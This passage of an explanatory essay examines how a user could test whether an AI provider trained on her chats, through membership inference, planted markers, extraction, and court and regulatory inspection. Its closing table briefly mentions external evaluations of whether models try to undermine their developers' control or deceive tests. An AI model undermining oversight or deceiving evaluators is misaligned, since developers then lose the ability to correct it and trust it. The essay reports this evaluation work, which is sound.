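But pooling makes any difference between the two sets easier to detect, whatever caused it. If the author's private drafts differ from the suspect texts by 0.18 standard deviations in style, 1,000 of them will produce the same convincing result even if the provider never trained on the suspect texts. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports false alarms even with blog posts by a single author on related topics. The researchers divided the posts at random and trained a model on one part, and the method wrongly indicated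 that the model had also been trained on posts left out of its training. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested several methods of this kind and found that just over 60% of the verdicts were correct.

The chemist has fewer texts than an author of several books. She could divide fifty long chats into a thousand passages, but passages from the same chat resemble each other, so they would provide much less evidence than a thousand independent texts. She would also need equally informal exchanges that no provider had seen, which hardly anyone has.

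### Why the false positive rate is unknown

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that better tests would not solve the underlying problem. To prove that a provider used a text, you have to show that the test would rarely raise an alarm if the provider had not used it. For a particular text, this means

false positive rate = P(alarm, if the provider had trained the same model without the text)

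To measure this, somebody would have to repeat the training without the text, preferably many times because training involves chance. Outsiders don't know what else was in the training data or exactly how the provider trained the model, and even one repetition would cost too much for them. Hayes and colleagues could measure their error rates only because they had chosen the data and trained thousands of small models themselves.

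In practice, testers keep the one model they have and vary the text, as the chemist did with her 200 unused pages. Zhang, Das and colleagues give an extreme example of how this can fail. Suppose that half of all possible training runs without her notes would produce a model that predicts them well, while no run would produce one that predicts the other pages well. From her 200 pages, she would then estimate a false positive rate of zero, when the true rate for her notes was 50%. She cannot check how far her own case is from this example.

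Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts raises a different problem, because other texts repeat details of the published version. Suppose J. K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random between "Harry Potter" and "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the books would still predict "Harry Potter" better, because reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia articles use that name. A fair comparison would need a world in which she had chosen "Leo Osborne" and those pages used that name instead.

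Fewer other texts repeat material from private notes than from a bestseller, so this objection is weaker for the chemist. It still applies, though, because her student may have given a talk, or she may have published part of the work before the provider trained the model. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag unused items that closely resemble training data. They point out that an accused company could use this in court to discredit the result.

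I read the argument as one about proof. A test can still change the chemist's estimate if she has good reason to think false alarms are rare. But when nobody can measure the false-alarm rate, she and the provider can each assume a rate that suits them.

### Random strings and long passages

The best reply is to test text that came partly from a random draw. The tester can then compare it with other strings the draw could have produced and calculate the false positive rate. Users can plant random strings in advance, but some texts already contain them. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses shortened web links and hashes, which are random-looking codes that programs compute from files. Anyone can generate more strings of the same kind, so a tester can make a fair comparison even for a model that already exists. On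 open models with known training data, the method detected datasets that had been used in training and produced no false alarms.

This could work for some programmers' chats, since they often contain hashes, as long as the string appears nowhere else. A chemist's notes usually don't contain hashes, and a privacy filter might remove any string that looks like a password.

Extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce a long passage, also avoids most of the problem. Zhang, Das and colleagues estimate the chance of a false positive as roughly

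number of prompts tried ÷ number of plausible continuations

If only two tokens were plausible at each of 50 positions, there would be about 10¹⁵ equally likely continuations. A tester who tried 1,000 prompts would have about one chance in a trillion of getting the right one by luck. The passage must be long and unusual, and the prompts must not reveal it.

Researchers can sometimes extract training text from commercial models. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. They recovered only 4.0% from GPT-4.1, and most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered no more than 10% of the text.

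Extracting a private text would be even stronger evidence than extracting a famous book, because the model could have got it from few other places. The chemist would have to use a new account, since a chatbot that can access her earlier conversations could repeat her notes without having been trained on them. If a model then produced three sentences from her notes word for word, coincidence would not be a serious explanation.

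A model probably wouldn't reproduce a user's conversations, even if the provider had trained it on them. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 training texts that their test had correctly flagged. The easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. People copy passages from famous books all over the internet, while a private chat may appear in the training data only once. Failing to extract a text therefore doesn't show that the provider didn't use it.

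### A private chat and a closed model

Most of these tests need the probability of every token, and commercial services often don't reveal it. Ahmed and colleagues received only text from the four systems they tested. Maini and colleagues assume that a court or another third party would get the probabilities from the provider. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) proposes a method that needs only the model's answers, but it doesn't work if the developer used fewer than half of the suspect texts. A provider that filters its chats heavily may well use fewer.

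Outsiders may also lack access to the model they need to test. OpenAI credited its Navier–Stokes proof to an internal system that it was still training during the search, so an outsider would have needed a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from the right moment. Testing a related public model is a poor substitute because it may have been trained on different conversations, and even when two models share the same training data, a test can give opposite results for the same text.

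Training on derived material is even harder to detect. If the provider turned the chemist's notes into an exam question, she doesn't have the text that the model trained on. Shi and colleagues note that nearly all the tests look for exact wording. A model could therefore learn her finding thoroughly from a paraphrase without assigning a higher probability to her own sentences.

She could instead test whether the model produces her recipe more often than others. Suppose 20 plausible salts, 10 concentrations and 5 warming times give 1,000 possible recipes. If all were equally likely, she would have about a 5% chance of getting hers by luck in 50 prompts. The real chance is higher because her recipe works, and a model that is good at battery chemistry should favour it even if it wasn't trained on her notes. As with a match between two results, better evidence would be a mistake or an arbitrary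 choice, such as an odd name she had invented for the treatment.

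## Planting markers in conversations and testing for them later

If the chemist's notes don't already contain an odd name, she can add one and check later whether a model has learned it. Mapmakers used the same trick, adding a fictitious street to a map so that a rival who copied the map would copy the street too. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) takes its title from this practice. A planted marker improves on the fictitious street because the chemist picks it at random, so she can calculate how often she would wrongly accuse a provider.

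### Why the marker has to be random

Suppose she makes up 1,000 names for her salt treatment, such as "the Velmor step", picks one at random and uses only that one in her chats. A year later, she measures the average surprise per token of all 1,000 names under a new model. If the provider trained on her chats, the name she used should be among the least surprising.

If the provider never used her chats, her draw had no effect on the model. The model will still find some names easier to predict than others, but only one name can come first, and she had one chance in 1,000 of drawing that one. With N names,

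P(the drawn name ranks in the top k, if the provider did not use the chats) ≤ k ÷ N

Coming first among 1,000 therefore has a p-value of 0.001, meaning an honest provider's model would produce this result at most once in 1,000 tests. Coming tenth has a p-value of 0.01.

This solves the problem that made membership scores hard to use as proof. Zhang, Das and colleagues point out that the chance in this formula comes from the draw, which the chemist controls, so she doesn't need to know anything about the training run or repeat it without her notes. The test is valid even if the model would give "Velmor" a high probability without having seen her notes, because she was no more likely to draw that name than any other.

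The formula holds only if every name was equally likely to be drawn and the draw affected nothing else the provider might train on. For example, if her student mentions "the Velmor step" in a public talk, a model could learn the name from the slides.

An alarm is much more likely to be right when the test has a low false positive rate. Suppose 1,000 researchers plant markers, the provider trains on the chats of 100 of them, and the marker comes first for 20 of those 100. Among the other 900, about one marker will come first by chance. About 96% of the alarms would be right, compared with 36% for the membership test in the earlier example.

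### A version that needs only answers

Many providers don't reveal token probabilities, but the chemist can also test a model by asking it questions. She invents 20 harmless facts about an imaginary battery project, such as its supplier's town and the colour of its logbook. She lists ten options for each fact, draws one at random and mentions it in her chats. Later she asks a model about each fact, giving it the ten options to choose from.

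A model that has not learned the facts should get about two right. The chance of eight or more is

P(8 or more correct) = Σ C(20, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9²⁰⁻ⁱ, for i from 8 to 20, ≈ 0.0004

where C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose which i answers are correct. Five or more would be much weaker evidence, because luck alone produces that about 4% of the time.

A model with no information about the logbook may still answer "blue" every time. The calculation allows for this, because blue had only a one in ten chance of being the colour she drew. If she had picked the colours herself, the calculation would be wrong, since people tend to choose the same colours that models give most often.

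### Rules for a fair test

Before she plants anything, the chemist should record the draw, the unused options, the questions, the models she will test and the score that will count as a detection. Otherwise a sceptic could say that she chose the "planted" options after seeing the answers. She can leave a dated copy with a lawyer, or publish only a hash of the file, which would keep the markers secret and let her prove later that she hadn't changed the file.

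The markers must stay off the web, because a chatbot can find a string online without having trained on it. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026), researchers put unique strings on test websites, waited two months and then questioned chatbots about the sites. To account for live search, they used one query designed to trigger it and another designed to draw on other sources. The chemist should also turn web search off.

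She should also use a fresh session with memory off, preferably in a new account, so that the chatbot can't look up her old chats. The provider may store her test questions and train on them too. If she tells a model that it got the logbook right, a later model might learn the answer from the test. She should therefore never reveal the correct answers, and it is safer to save some facts for testing later models.

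Repeated testing also produces false alarms. If she tests four providers' models five times each and accepts any result with a p-value below 0.01, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. She can correct for this by dividing the threshold by the 20 tests, which gives 0.0005. Eight correct answers out of 20 on a single test would just pass.

She can learn more by planting different markers in two accounts, one that allows training and one that has opted out. If only the first set turns up, the provider has done what it said it would. If the second set turns up too, the provider has probably broken its promise. If neither does, the test may be too weak, so the absence of the opted-out account's markers shouldn't reassure her.

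### How many repetitions the experiments needed

In the early experiments, researchers planted markers in documents that developers use for pretraining. Meeus and colleagues inserted passages of generated text into 7,500 books and helped to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens, including those books. The table shows the AUC of their best test, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

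| Length of the passage | 10 repetitions | 100 repetitions | 1,000 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

A 50-token passage was undetectable after 100 repetitions. The best result, an AUC of 0.748, required a long passage to appear 1,000 times in one book, and the model trained on each book twice. Odd passages were easier to detect than ordinary ones. Among the longest and most repeated passages, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for ordinary ones to 0.8 for odd ones.

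Larger models remember more of their training data. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) proposed planting one random string across a collection of documents and comparing it with strings nobody had planted. The researchers tested this on BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, using hashes that were already in its training data. Detection became reliable once a hash had occurred about 90 times, though some of the longest hashes gave very strong results after only 12 occurrences.

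Two long hashes gave weak results even though they appeared many times, because most of those appearances were in the same document. The chemist would therefore probably do better to mention a marker once in each of fifty chats than fifty times in one.

Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, found a way to avoid repetition. They had a language model write several versions of each text, with a secret random key influencing the choice of words in each version. They released one version, kept the rest private and later tested whether a model predicted the released versions better than the private ones. The method detected all four collections they planted, with p-values between 0.0007 and 0.000007, even though each text appeared only once in the training data. It gave no false positives on texts the model had not trained on.

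STAMP relies on many texts instead of repetition, and it needed about 600 for consistent detection. The chemist could adapt it by writing two versions of every message and tossing a coin to decide which one to send. If the provider didn't train on her chats, a later model should assign a higher probability to the version she sent about half the time. If it did so for 340 of 600 messages, the p-value would be about 0.0006. Most people would give up well before 600 messages, though software could do the rewriting. The method also requires token probabilities, and Rastogi and colleagues tested it only on a 1-billion-parameter model that they trained further on 6.7 billion tokens.

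The closest experiment to the test with 20 facts is *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invented Heritage Pie, an Argentine dish containing pheasant, okra and papaya. In small models, 256 documents about the pie were enough for a statistically significant result whatever their length, and fewer were enough when the documents were longer. The researchers then added 1,000 documents to the further training of a 7-billion-parameter model. After another round of training on trivia questions, the model answered questions about the pie correctly 76.5% of the time, so they could test it without access to token probabilities. But those documents made up about 0.5% of the added training data, and no single user of a large chatbot could contribute that large a share.

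Pretraining on one person's chats is therefore unlikely to leave a detectable marker. Fifty mentions fall short of the 90 needed for BLOOM, and providers now train on far more text than BLOOM's developers did. A university might have a better chance if hundreds of researchers planted the same marker and nobody published it.

### Markers in fine-tuning on chats

Fine-tuning needs fewer repetitions of a marker, but the way a provider uses chats can hide the marker completely. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model to sort bank customers' questions by topic. They added invented customers, each with a random four-digit code that the model had to include in its answer. In some runs, they blacked out the code in the customer's message.

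They then hid the code and ranked it among all 10,000 possible codes. When the message had not contained the code during training, the typical code ranked first after 16 repetitions. When the message had contained the code, the typical code still ranked no better than about 4,300th after 64 repetitions, which is close to chance. In that case, the model had learned to copy the code from the message instead of memorizing it.

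This weakens the chemist's test. Fine-tuning usually trains the model only to produce the answers in a chat, not the user's messages. If she types "the Velmor step" and the model repeats it, training on that chat may only teach the model to repeat whatever name a user gives it. A low score would then show very little about whether the provider had used the chat.

She might get around this by disguising the marker. When Schwarzschild and colleagues scrambled the code in the message so that the model had to decode it, it usually left a trace between the two extremes. So she could write the name in binary and ask the model to translate it, but that would be a strange request in a chat about batteries, and a filter might remove it.

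When a code appears during training also matters, and users can't see this. In one small model, moving a code's eight appearances from the first fifth of training to the last fifth improved its typical rank from about 1,040th to 90th. The effect was reversed in the larger model, where training made progressively smaller adjustments. Early codes typically ranked about 23rd there, and late ones about 4,000th.

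Other people's markers can also affect the result. In a model that reads screenshots, a code that appeared once typically ranked about 1,160th out of 20,000, but about 160th when the researchers added other codes that were repeated more often. If many users planted markers, each marker might therefore become easier to detect. The false positive rate would stay the same, because it depends only on each user's own random draw.

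### Training on ratings

A text marker is nearly useless if the provider uses a user's chats only for reinforcement learning. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) planted random text in documents that a model was discussing with users, and their test scored an AUC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

The three Google researchers then tried to teach the model a habit instead of planting a text. They put a rare trigger in some documents, asked for an odd style, such as a signature in capital letters, when the trigger appeared, and gave better ratings to answers that used that style. If the provider trains on the documents and ratings, the model should become slightly more likely to use the style when the trigger appears in a new document.

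They trained 100 small models, half with the documents and half without. When 1% of the training data contained the trigger, the test identified 67% of the models trained on the documents, with a false positive rate of 10%. That is an improvement, but if only one provider in ten broke its promise, fewer than half of the positive results would be correct. A user could probably lower the false positive rate by choosing the trigger at random and comparing its results with those of triggers she never used.

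One per cent of the training data can also be a small number of chats. The reinforcement learning for InstructGPT used about 31,000 examples, so 310 rated chats would have been enough, and a determined group of users could produce that many. But the provider would have to select those chats for training, and the signal disappeared below 0.1%. Providers may also use far more data now.

### What removes a marker before training

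Providers clean their training data, which can remove some kinds of markers more easily than others. Cui and colleagues found that a standard filter for duplicates removed about half of the passages that repeated the same wording. It missed random strings of ten characters, but a filter designed to find markers caught them because ordinary text rarely contains anything similar. Invented facts got past every filter they tried because each document worded them differently.

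Varying a marker's wording makes its trace a little weaker. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) studies a compromise in which the tester plants near-copies of one passage instead of exact duplicates. For a chemist, invented facts are probably the best choice because they look like the rest of her notes.

Selection may be a bigger obstacle than cleaning. If a provider kept a random 2% of its chats, a marker planted in fifty chats would survive in about one. If the provider turned her notes into exam questions, it might keep the salt and the warming time but drop the logbook, which has nothing to do with the chemistry. The valuable part of her work would then go into the training without the marker.

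She also can't test a model that a provider has not released, such as the internal system behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Finding her marker in a later public model would show that OpenAI had used her chats at some point, but not that the internal system had learned from them. Markers of this kind can't show whether an employee has read a chat, either.

### What a negative result is worth

Suppose the provider used her chats and the model learned four of her 20 facts. It would get those four right and guess the rest, for an average of 5.6 correct answers. It would reach the threshold of eight only about 7% of the time. If it had learned six facts, it would still fall short more than half the time.

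A negative result is informative only if the test would probably have detected use. If she starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the provider used her chats, and the test detects use 7% of the time, a negative result lowers her estimate only to 9.4%. A test that detected use 95% of the time would lower it to about 0.6%. She can estimate this detection rate only by planting markers in chats that she knows the provider used, and providers don't tell users which chats they used.

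A test that works in the laboratory can also fail on a commercial model. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) looked for a different kind of mark, a statistical pattern that Anthropic says it puts in Claude's output. The published test found the pattern in a model on the researcher's own computer but not in Claude, in any of ten configurations. Further experiments showed that one technical choice in how a provider applies such a mark can suppress it in exactly the places the test measures. Desyatirikov warns that the negative result does not prove the mark is absent, and the same caution applies to negative results from tests for planted markers.

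During the Navier–Stokes dispute, a user of an online forum reported putting hundreds of marker strings into chats with all the big providers. The user said the "hit rate" was "very low" and took this as a sign that the companies were not yet training on such chats effectively. This is only an anecdote, and the user didn't say how the test worked, which settings the accounts had, how often each string appeared, or whether strings that nobody had planted had a lower hit rate. A "very low" rate also suggests that some strings did come back. If even one long random string really came back from a model with no memory or web access, that would be strong evidence of training, and much more informative than the hundreds of misses.

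### ICANN's test searches

Twenty years ago, people who wanted to register a website address had a suspicion much like the chemist's. They would search for a name, find it was available, and later discover that somebody else had taken it. They suspected that companies with access to their searches were buying the names to resell them, a practice called front-running. ICANN, the organisation that oversees internet addresses, began investigating in October 2007, according to The Register's *ICANN investigates domain name sharp practice* (2007).

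An ICANN committee asked for examples of domain name front-running and received 120. Pinsent Masons' *investigation finds no evidence of front running* reports that the committee found no wrongdoing in any of them. Front-running was technically possible. Mondaq's *domain name update front running* mentions one method the committee listed, which was software on users' computers that secretly passed on their searches. But two people can think of the same name by coincidence. The complaints had the same weakness as the disputes of 2026, since only people who had seen a name they wanted get taken had a reason to write in.

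ICANN then commissioned an experiment, which it announced in *Results of Domain Name Front Running Study*. Benjamin Edelman, an internet security expert, looked up unregistered domain names on many websites and later checked whether anyone had registered them. He found no evidence of front-running in three rounds of tests. By the end of the third round, nobody had registered any of the names from the first.

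This was better evidence than the complaints, because Edelman chose the names before anything had happened to them. A test like this can also put a rough upper limit on how common the practice is. In a hypothetical example, if one search in 200 led to a registration the tester could see, 600 independent searches would have only about a 5% chance of finding none. But Edelman could not rule out front-running on other sites or from other sources of data, and told Out-Law, a legal news service, that he had "simply failed to find evidence".

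Edelman had checked the DNS, the directory that computers use to find websites, and critics thought this might have been the wrong place to look. Aaron (2009) pointed out that a registered name doesn't always appear there and that only the registry, which keeps the official list, could have settled the matter. Sullivan (2009), in *ICANN study on domain front-running*, argued that front-runners would probably hold a name only during the short period when they could still cancel it, so he expected such names not to show up. He called the report harmful because "it looks like a result, but it isn't one", and feared nobody would now pay for a better study.

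When asked which registration companies he had tested, Edelman replied that he "didn't keep specific record of that", in a message that Konings (2009) forwarded. He had sensibly picked sites that an ordinary person might find through a search engine, but without a full record nobody could repeat the test on the same companies or say which ones had passed.

The bait must also be attractive, because a front-runner has no reason to buy a name that nobody else would want. *Understanding domain registration abuses* later tested for front-running with attractive names based on current events. A similar test for direct access to chats would need a false lead that looked valuable enough for an AI company to pursue. Registering a name costs a few dollars, but following up a promising theorem or battery treatment can cost far more. A company that found that a false lead didn't work would also have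 no reason to publish anything.

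## What courts, regulators and auditors can find out from inside

ICANN's critics pointed out that only the registry had the official list of registered names. An AI provider similarly holds records that could show much of what the chemist wants to know. Courts, regulators and visiting auditors can sometimes get access to these records, and employees can already see some of them.

### The records an inspector would need

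Suppose an inspector with unlimited access investigates the chemist's complaint. In this invented case, the chemist pasted her notes into a personal account on 3 March and switched training off on 10 June. The provider copied a batch of chats into a training dataset on 1 May and trained a model from 15 May to 20 July. On 2 August it set agents running that model to work on batteries, and two days later the agents found the salt treatment.

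| Record | What the inspector would check | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Account settings, ratings and terms, by date | Whether the provider had permission on 1 May | Whether any use was wrongful |
| Retention and deletion logs | Which copies of the notes existed on 1 May and 2 August | Whether either kind of use was possible |
| Staff access logs | Who opened the chat, when and for what reason | Direct access |
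| Agents' retrieval logs | Which files and web pages the agents opened | Direct access |
| Dataset manifests (lists of what went into each dataset) | Whether the notes, or anything derived from them, are listed | Training use |
| Filters | Whether they would have kept or dropped chats like hers | Training use |
| Checkpoint dates | Which version of the model the agents ran, and what it had trained on by then | Training use |

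Direct access is easier to investigate. An empty access log is good evidence only if nobody can read a chat without creating an entry, so the inspector would also check permissions. Proof that the agents' accounts had no permission to open stored chats would be stronger evidence than an empty log. The inspector would have to look for copies too, because an employee who exports a thousand chats to a spreadsheet may leave only one log entry, no matter how many colleagues read the spreadsheet.

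Dates alone can sometimes settle whether a model was trained on a user's chats. If the provider had built its only dataset of chats on 1 March, that dataset could not have included notes from 3 March. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, OpenAI could support its two-month denial by showing the date of the newest user conversation in the model's training data.

The inspector also needs the exact terms that applied on each date. An archived version of Anthropic's business terms bars the company from training on customers' content "from paid Services", so a customer who used free credits might have to argue about whether the service counted as paid.

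Access to the dataset would make planted markers far more useful. From outside, the chemist can detect "the Velmor step" only if a model has learned it, which could take dozens of repetitions. An inspector could search the dataset for the name, and one copy would be enough.

These records can show whether the provider used her chat and help show whether that use was wrongful, but they are much weaker evidence that the chat influenced the agents' result. The agents' transcripts might show that they tested forty salts before reaching hers, which would suggest that they found it independently. But training on her chat could have made them more likely to include that salt. If the provider used the chat only in a short fine-tuning stage, it could repeat that stage without the chat and compare the two models. That would cost much less than repeating the whole training run, although a single comparison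 might reflect chance differences between runs.

### How de-identification hides the answer from both sides

Once the provider has removed the link between the chemist's chat and her account, even the inspector would have to search the dataset for her recipe instead of her name. A matching chat might be hers, her student's, or from another laboratory with the same idea. Finding no match would not prove that the provider hadn't used her chat, because it might have turned her notes into an exam question with different wording.

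This can also prevent an innocent provider from clearing itself. Suppose the chemist had opted out in February and the provider had respected her choice. If the chats were still linked to accounts, the provider could show that none of hers were in the dataset. Without that link, the inspector might find a very similar chat from a stranger who had allowed training, and the provider could not prove whose it was.

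The inspector could still test the process. The provider must check each account's setting before it cuts the link, so the inspector could open 100 test accounts, opt out with half of them and enter a different random string in each. Once the next batch of chats has gone through that check, it should contain no strings from the opted-out accounts. If the check failed for 6% of opted-out accounts, though, a test of 50 would miss the fault about one time in twenty. The test would also show only how the system works now, but the chemist's complaint is about last year. To investigate that complaint, the inspector would need old versions of the software and records that the provider could not have altered since, which some of the technical proofs are meant to provide.

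### What a plaintiff must show before discovery

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its employees under oath. This stage, called discovery, could cover every record in the table. But the defendant can first ask the judge to dismiss the case, and judges often delay discovery until they rule on that request. To avoid dismissal, the complaint must allege facts that would make the claim plausible if true.

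The Supreme Court set this standard in 2007 in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*. Customers had accused regional telephone companies of secretly agreeing not to compete, and their main evidence was that each company had stayed out of the others' territory. The Court found this insufficient because each company had its own reasons to stay out. A match between the chemist's notes and a provider's result has the same weakness if the provider could easily have found the treatment independently. Judges don't apply Bayes' theorem to complaints, but a match that leaves the probability of use at 9.5% would probably not get her into discovery. She would probably get discovery if the provider's result repeated a peculiar mistake from her notes.

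A user who sues may also have to say which model used her conversations. Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that a judge dismissed claims about ten of Google's AI models because the plaintiffs, who were suing over creative works, had not connected their works to those models. A user whose chat went into an unnamed internal model has even less information with which to make that connection.

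If the chemist sued for theft of a trade secret in California, state law would require her to identify the secret with reasonable particularity before she could begin discovery about it. She could do this under seal, but the provider might argue that she had already given the secret away under terms that allowed training. A consumer's contract may also require private arbitration, where discovery is usually narrower.

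### The LinkedIn lawsuit

In August 2024 LinkedIn, the professional network owned by Microsoft, introduced a setting that allowed it to use members' data for AI training, and turned it on by default. It updated its privacy policy in September. In January 2025 Alessandro De La Torre, who paid for a Premium account, sued on behalf of similar customers, alleging that LinkedIn had shared private messages with outside companies to train AI. The complaint claimed breach of contract and violations of a federal law protecting stored communications and California's law against unfair competition, according to Fordham University's *LinkedIn Accused of Using Private Messages to Train AI Models*.

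The new policy was a reason to ask questions, but it did not show that anybody had trained AI on a private message. Insurance Journal's *LinkedIn Lawsuit Over Use of Customer Data for AI Models Is Dismissed* (2025) reports that De La Torre withdrew the case after nine days. Bloomberg Law's *Claims That LinkedIn Trained AI With Personal Data Are Scrapped* (2025) notes that the dismissal was "without prejudice", meaning the claims could be brought again.

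The plaintiff's lawyers seem to have dropped the case because of what LinkedIn showed them. PYMNTS's *LinkedIn AI Training Data Lawsuit Dismissed* quotes one of them, Eli Wade-Scott, as saying that LinkedIn "has shown us evidence that it did not use their private messages" for training. LinkedIn called the suit baseless. Neither statement describes the evidence, so outsiders have to rely on the lawyers' judgment. Their withdrawal is fairly persuasive because they had a financial interest in finding a good case.

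So a company can sometimes convince an opponent quickly without publishing its records. But LinkedIn had an easier task than the chemist's provider would. It had to show that it had used no private messages, perhaps by showing that its training system had no connection to them. A chatbot provider that trains on millions of chats would have to show that one particular chat was not among them.

Other software companies have faced similar suspicions. In November 2025, customers of the design tool Figma sued it for allegedly training AI on their designs without permission. Figma said it does not do so without explicit authorisation.

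### What discovery has revealed

Discovery has exposed training data in disputes over books. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. They had a good starting point because their complaint could cite Books3, a publicly circulated collection of pirated books that anyone could check for particular titles.

The evidence covered much more than Books3. Judge William Alsup wrote in a June 2025 order that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, including at least five million from the pirate site LibGen. He also described how Anthropic made a working copy of each book it chose for training, removed material such as page numbers, and converted the cleaned text into tokens. Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle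 the case.

Discovery can reveal facts that no statistical test from outside would find, including where a company obtained its data. A book is easier to trace than a de-identified chat because it keeps its title and distinctive text.

Lawsuits can also expose the chats of users who have nothing to do with the dispute. In the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs' lawyers 20 million de-identified conversations. A search for one chemist's notes could require similar access to the chats of thousands of others, and a judge would have to weigh their privacy against the value of her claim.

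### The Irish regulator's statement

A regulator can investigate without waiting for someone to bring a plausible complaint. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, national authorities can demand information, audit a company and enter its premises. They can also ban a use of personal data, order a company to erase the data, and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator for many American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland.

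On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission announced that several companies had planned to train AI models on data from private message services, such as email and direct messages. According to its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), they would have extracted the data when users connected AI agents or similar tools to their accounts. After "extensive engagement", the companies committed not to train on private communications. The regulator considers such training a breach of the GDPR, partly because it would affect people who had only written to someone who used an agent.

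This is strong evidence of what some companies wanted to do, since it comes from a regulator that had discussed the plans with them. It also shows that a regulator can stop a practice before users have any reason to suspect it. But the statement does not report that any company had already trained on private messages. The regulator did not name the companies, their products or the tools involved, and it did not publish the commitments or explain how it would check them.

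If the chemist lived in the EU and connected an agent to her mailbox, the commitments should keep her emails to her student out of training, as long as the company behind the agent had made them. They do not clearly cover what she types into a chatbot herself. On training in general, the regulator reminded people of their right to opt out and advised them to read the companies' policies.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission questions companies and makes recommendations to them, which it calls supervision. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers five years of this work with AI, including companies' legal basis for using data and people's right to object. The commission can also go to court, as it did in August 2024, when it asked Ireland's High Court to stop the social network X from training Grok on European users' public posts. X agreed to suspend the practice,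 and later made the commitment permanent for posts it had collected that summer.

A European user can also ask a provider what personal data it holds about her and how it uses it. De-identification can block this request too. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a provider that can show it can no longer tell which data is hers does not have to answer, unless she supplies information that makes identification possible. The chemist could send a distinctive sentence from her notes and ask the provider to search for it, but it is harder to predict whether an authority would make the provider search a whole training dataset for one sentence.

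A more basic limit of the GDPR is that it protects only personal data. Her notes are personal data while they are linked to her, but the salt treatment is not information about a person. Once a provider truly anonymizes the notes, the law no longer applies to them, even if they still contain the whole discovery.

### Orders to delete a model

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has sometimes made them delete models as well as data. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, resembles the chemist's case. Everalbum had told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but for most users it was already on and they could not turn it off.

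According to the FTC, Everalbum combined millions of faces from users' photos with public images to develop its face recognition technology, some of which it sold to other businesses. Its settlement with the FTC required the company to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. NBC News had published the first public evidence of the practice in 2019. In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission.

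FTC staff warned in January 2024 that AI companies could face the same remedy if they broke their promises about customers' data. Losing a leading model could cost a large provider far more than compensating one user, so the threat raises the expected cost of secret use. The threat is less credible when the breach is small. A regulator might well order a company to delete a model that depended on millions of misused photos, but it is unlikely to order the deletion of a language model over one chemist's notes. The chemist also can't force the FTC to take up her complaint, because the agency chooses its own cases.

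### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. The evaluators are there to study different questions, so their work is not the inspection the chemist needs.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, would get "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redaction of certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

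METR's first report under this kind of access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic would probably redact evidence from an audit of training on user data too, because it counts training information as commercially sensitive. A conclusion without the evidence might be enough for the chemist if she trusted the auditor, as it apparently was for the LinkedIn users who had to rely on their lawyers.

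In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Their published tasks all concern how models behave and how well the company monitors them.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | Relevant access or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Six people for four months; access to relevant training data and checkpoints |
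| Goodfire | Studying the inside of models to monitor and correct training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Can examine checkpoints and the model's attempts during training |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |

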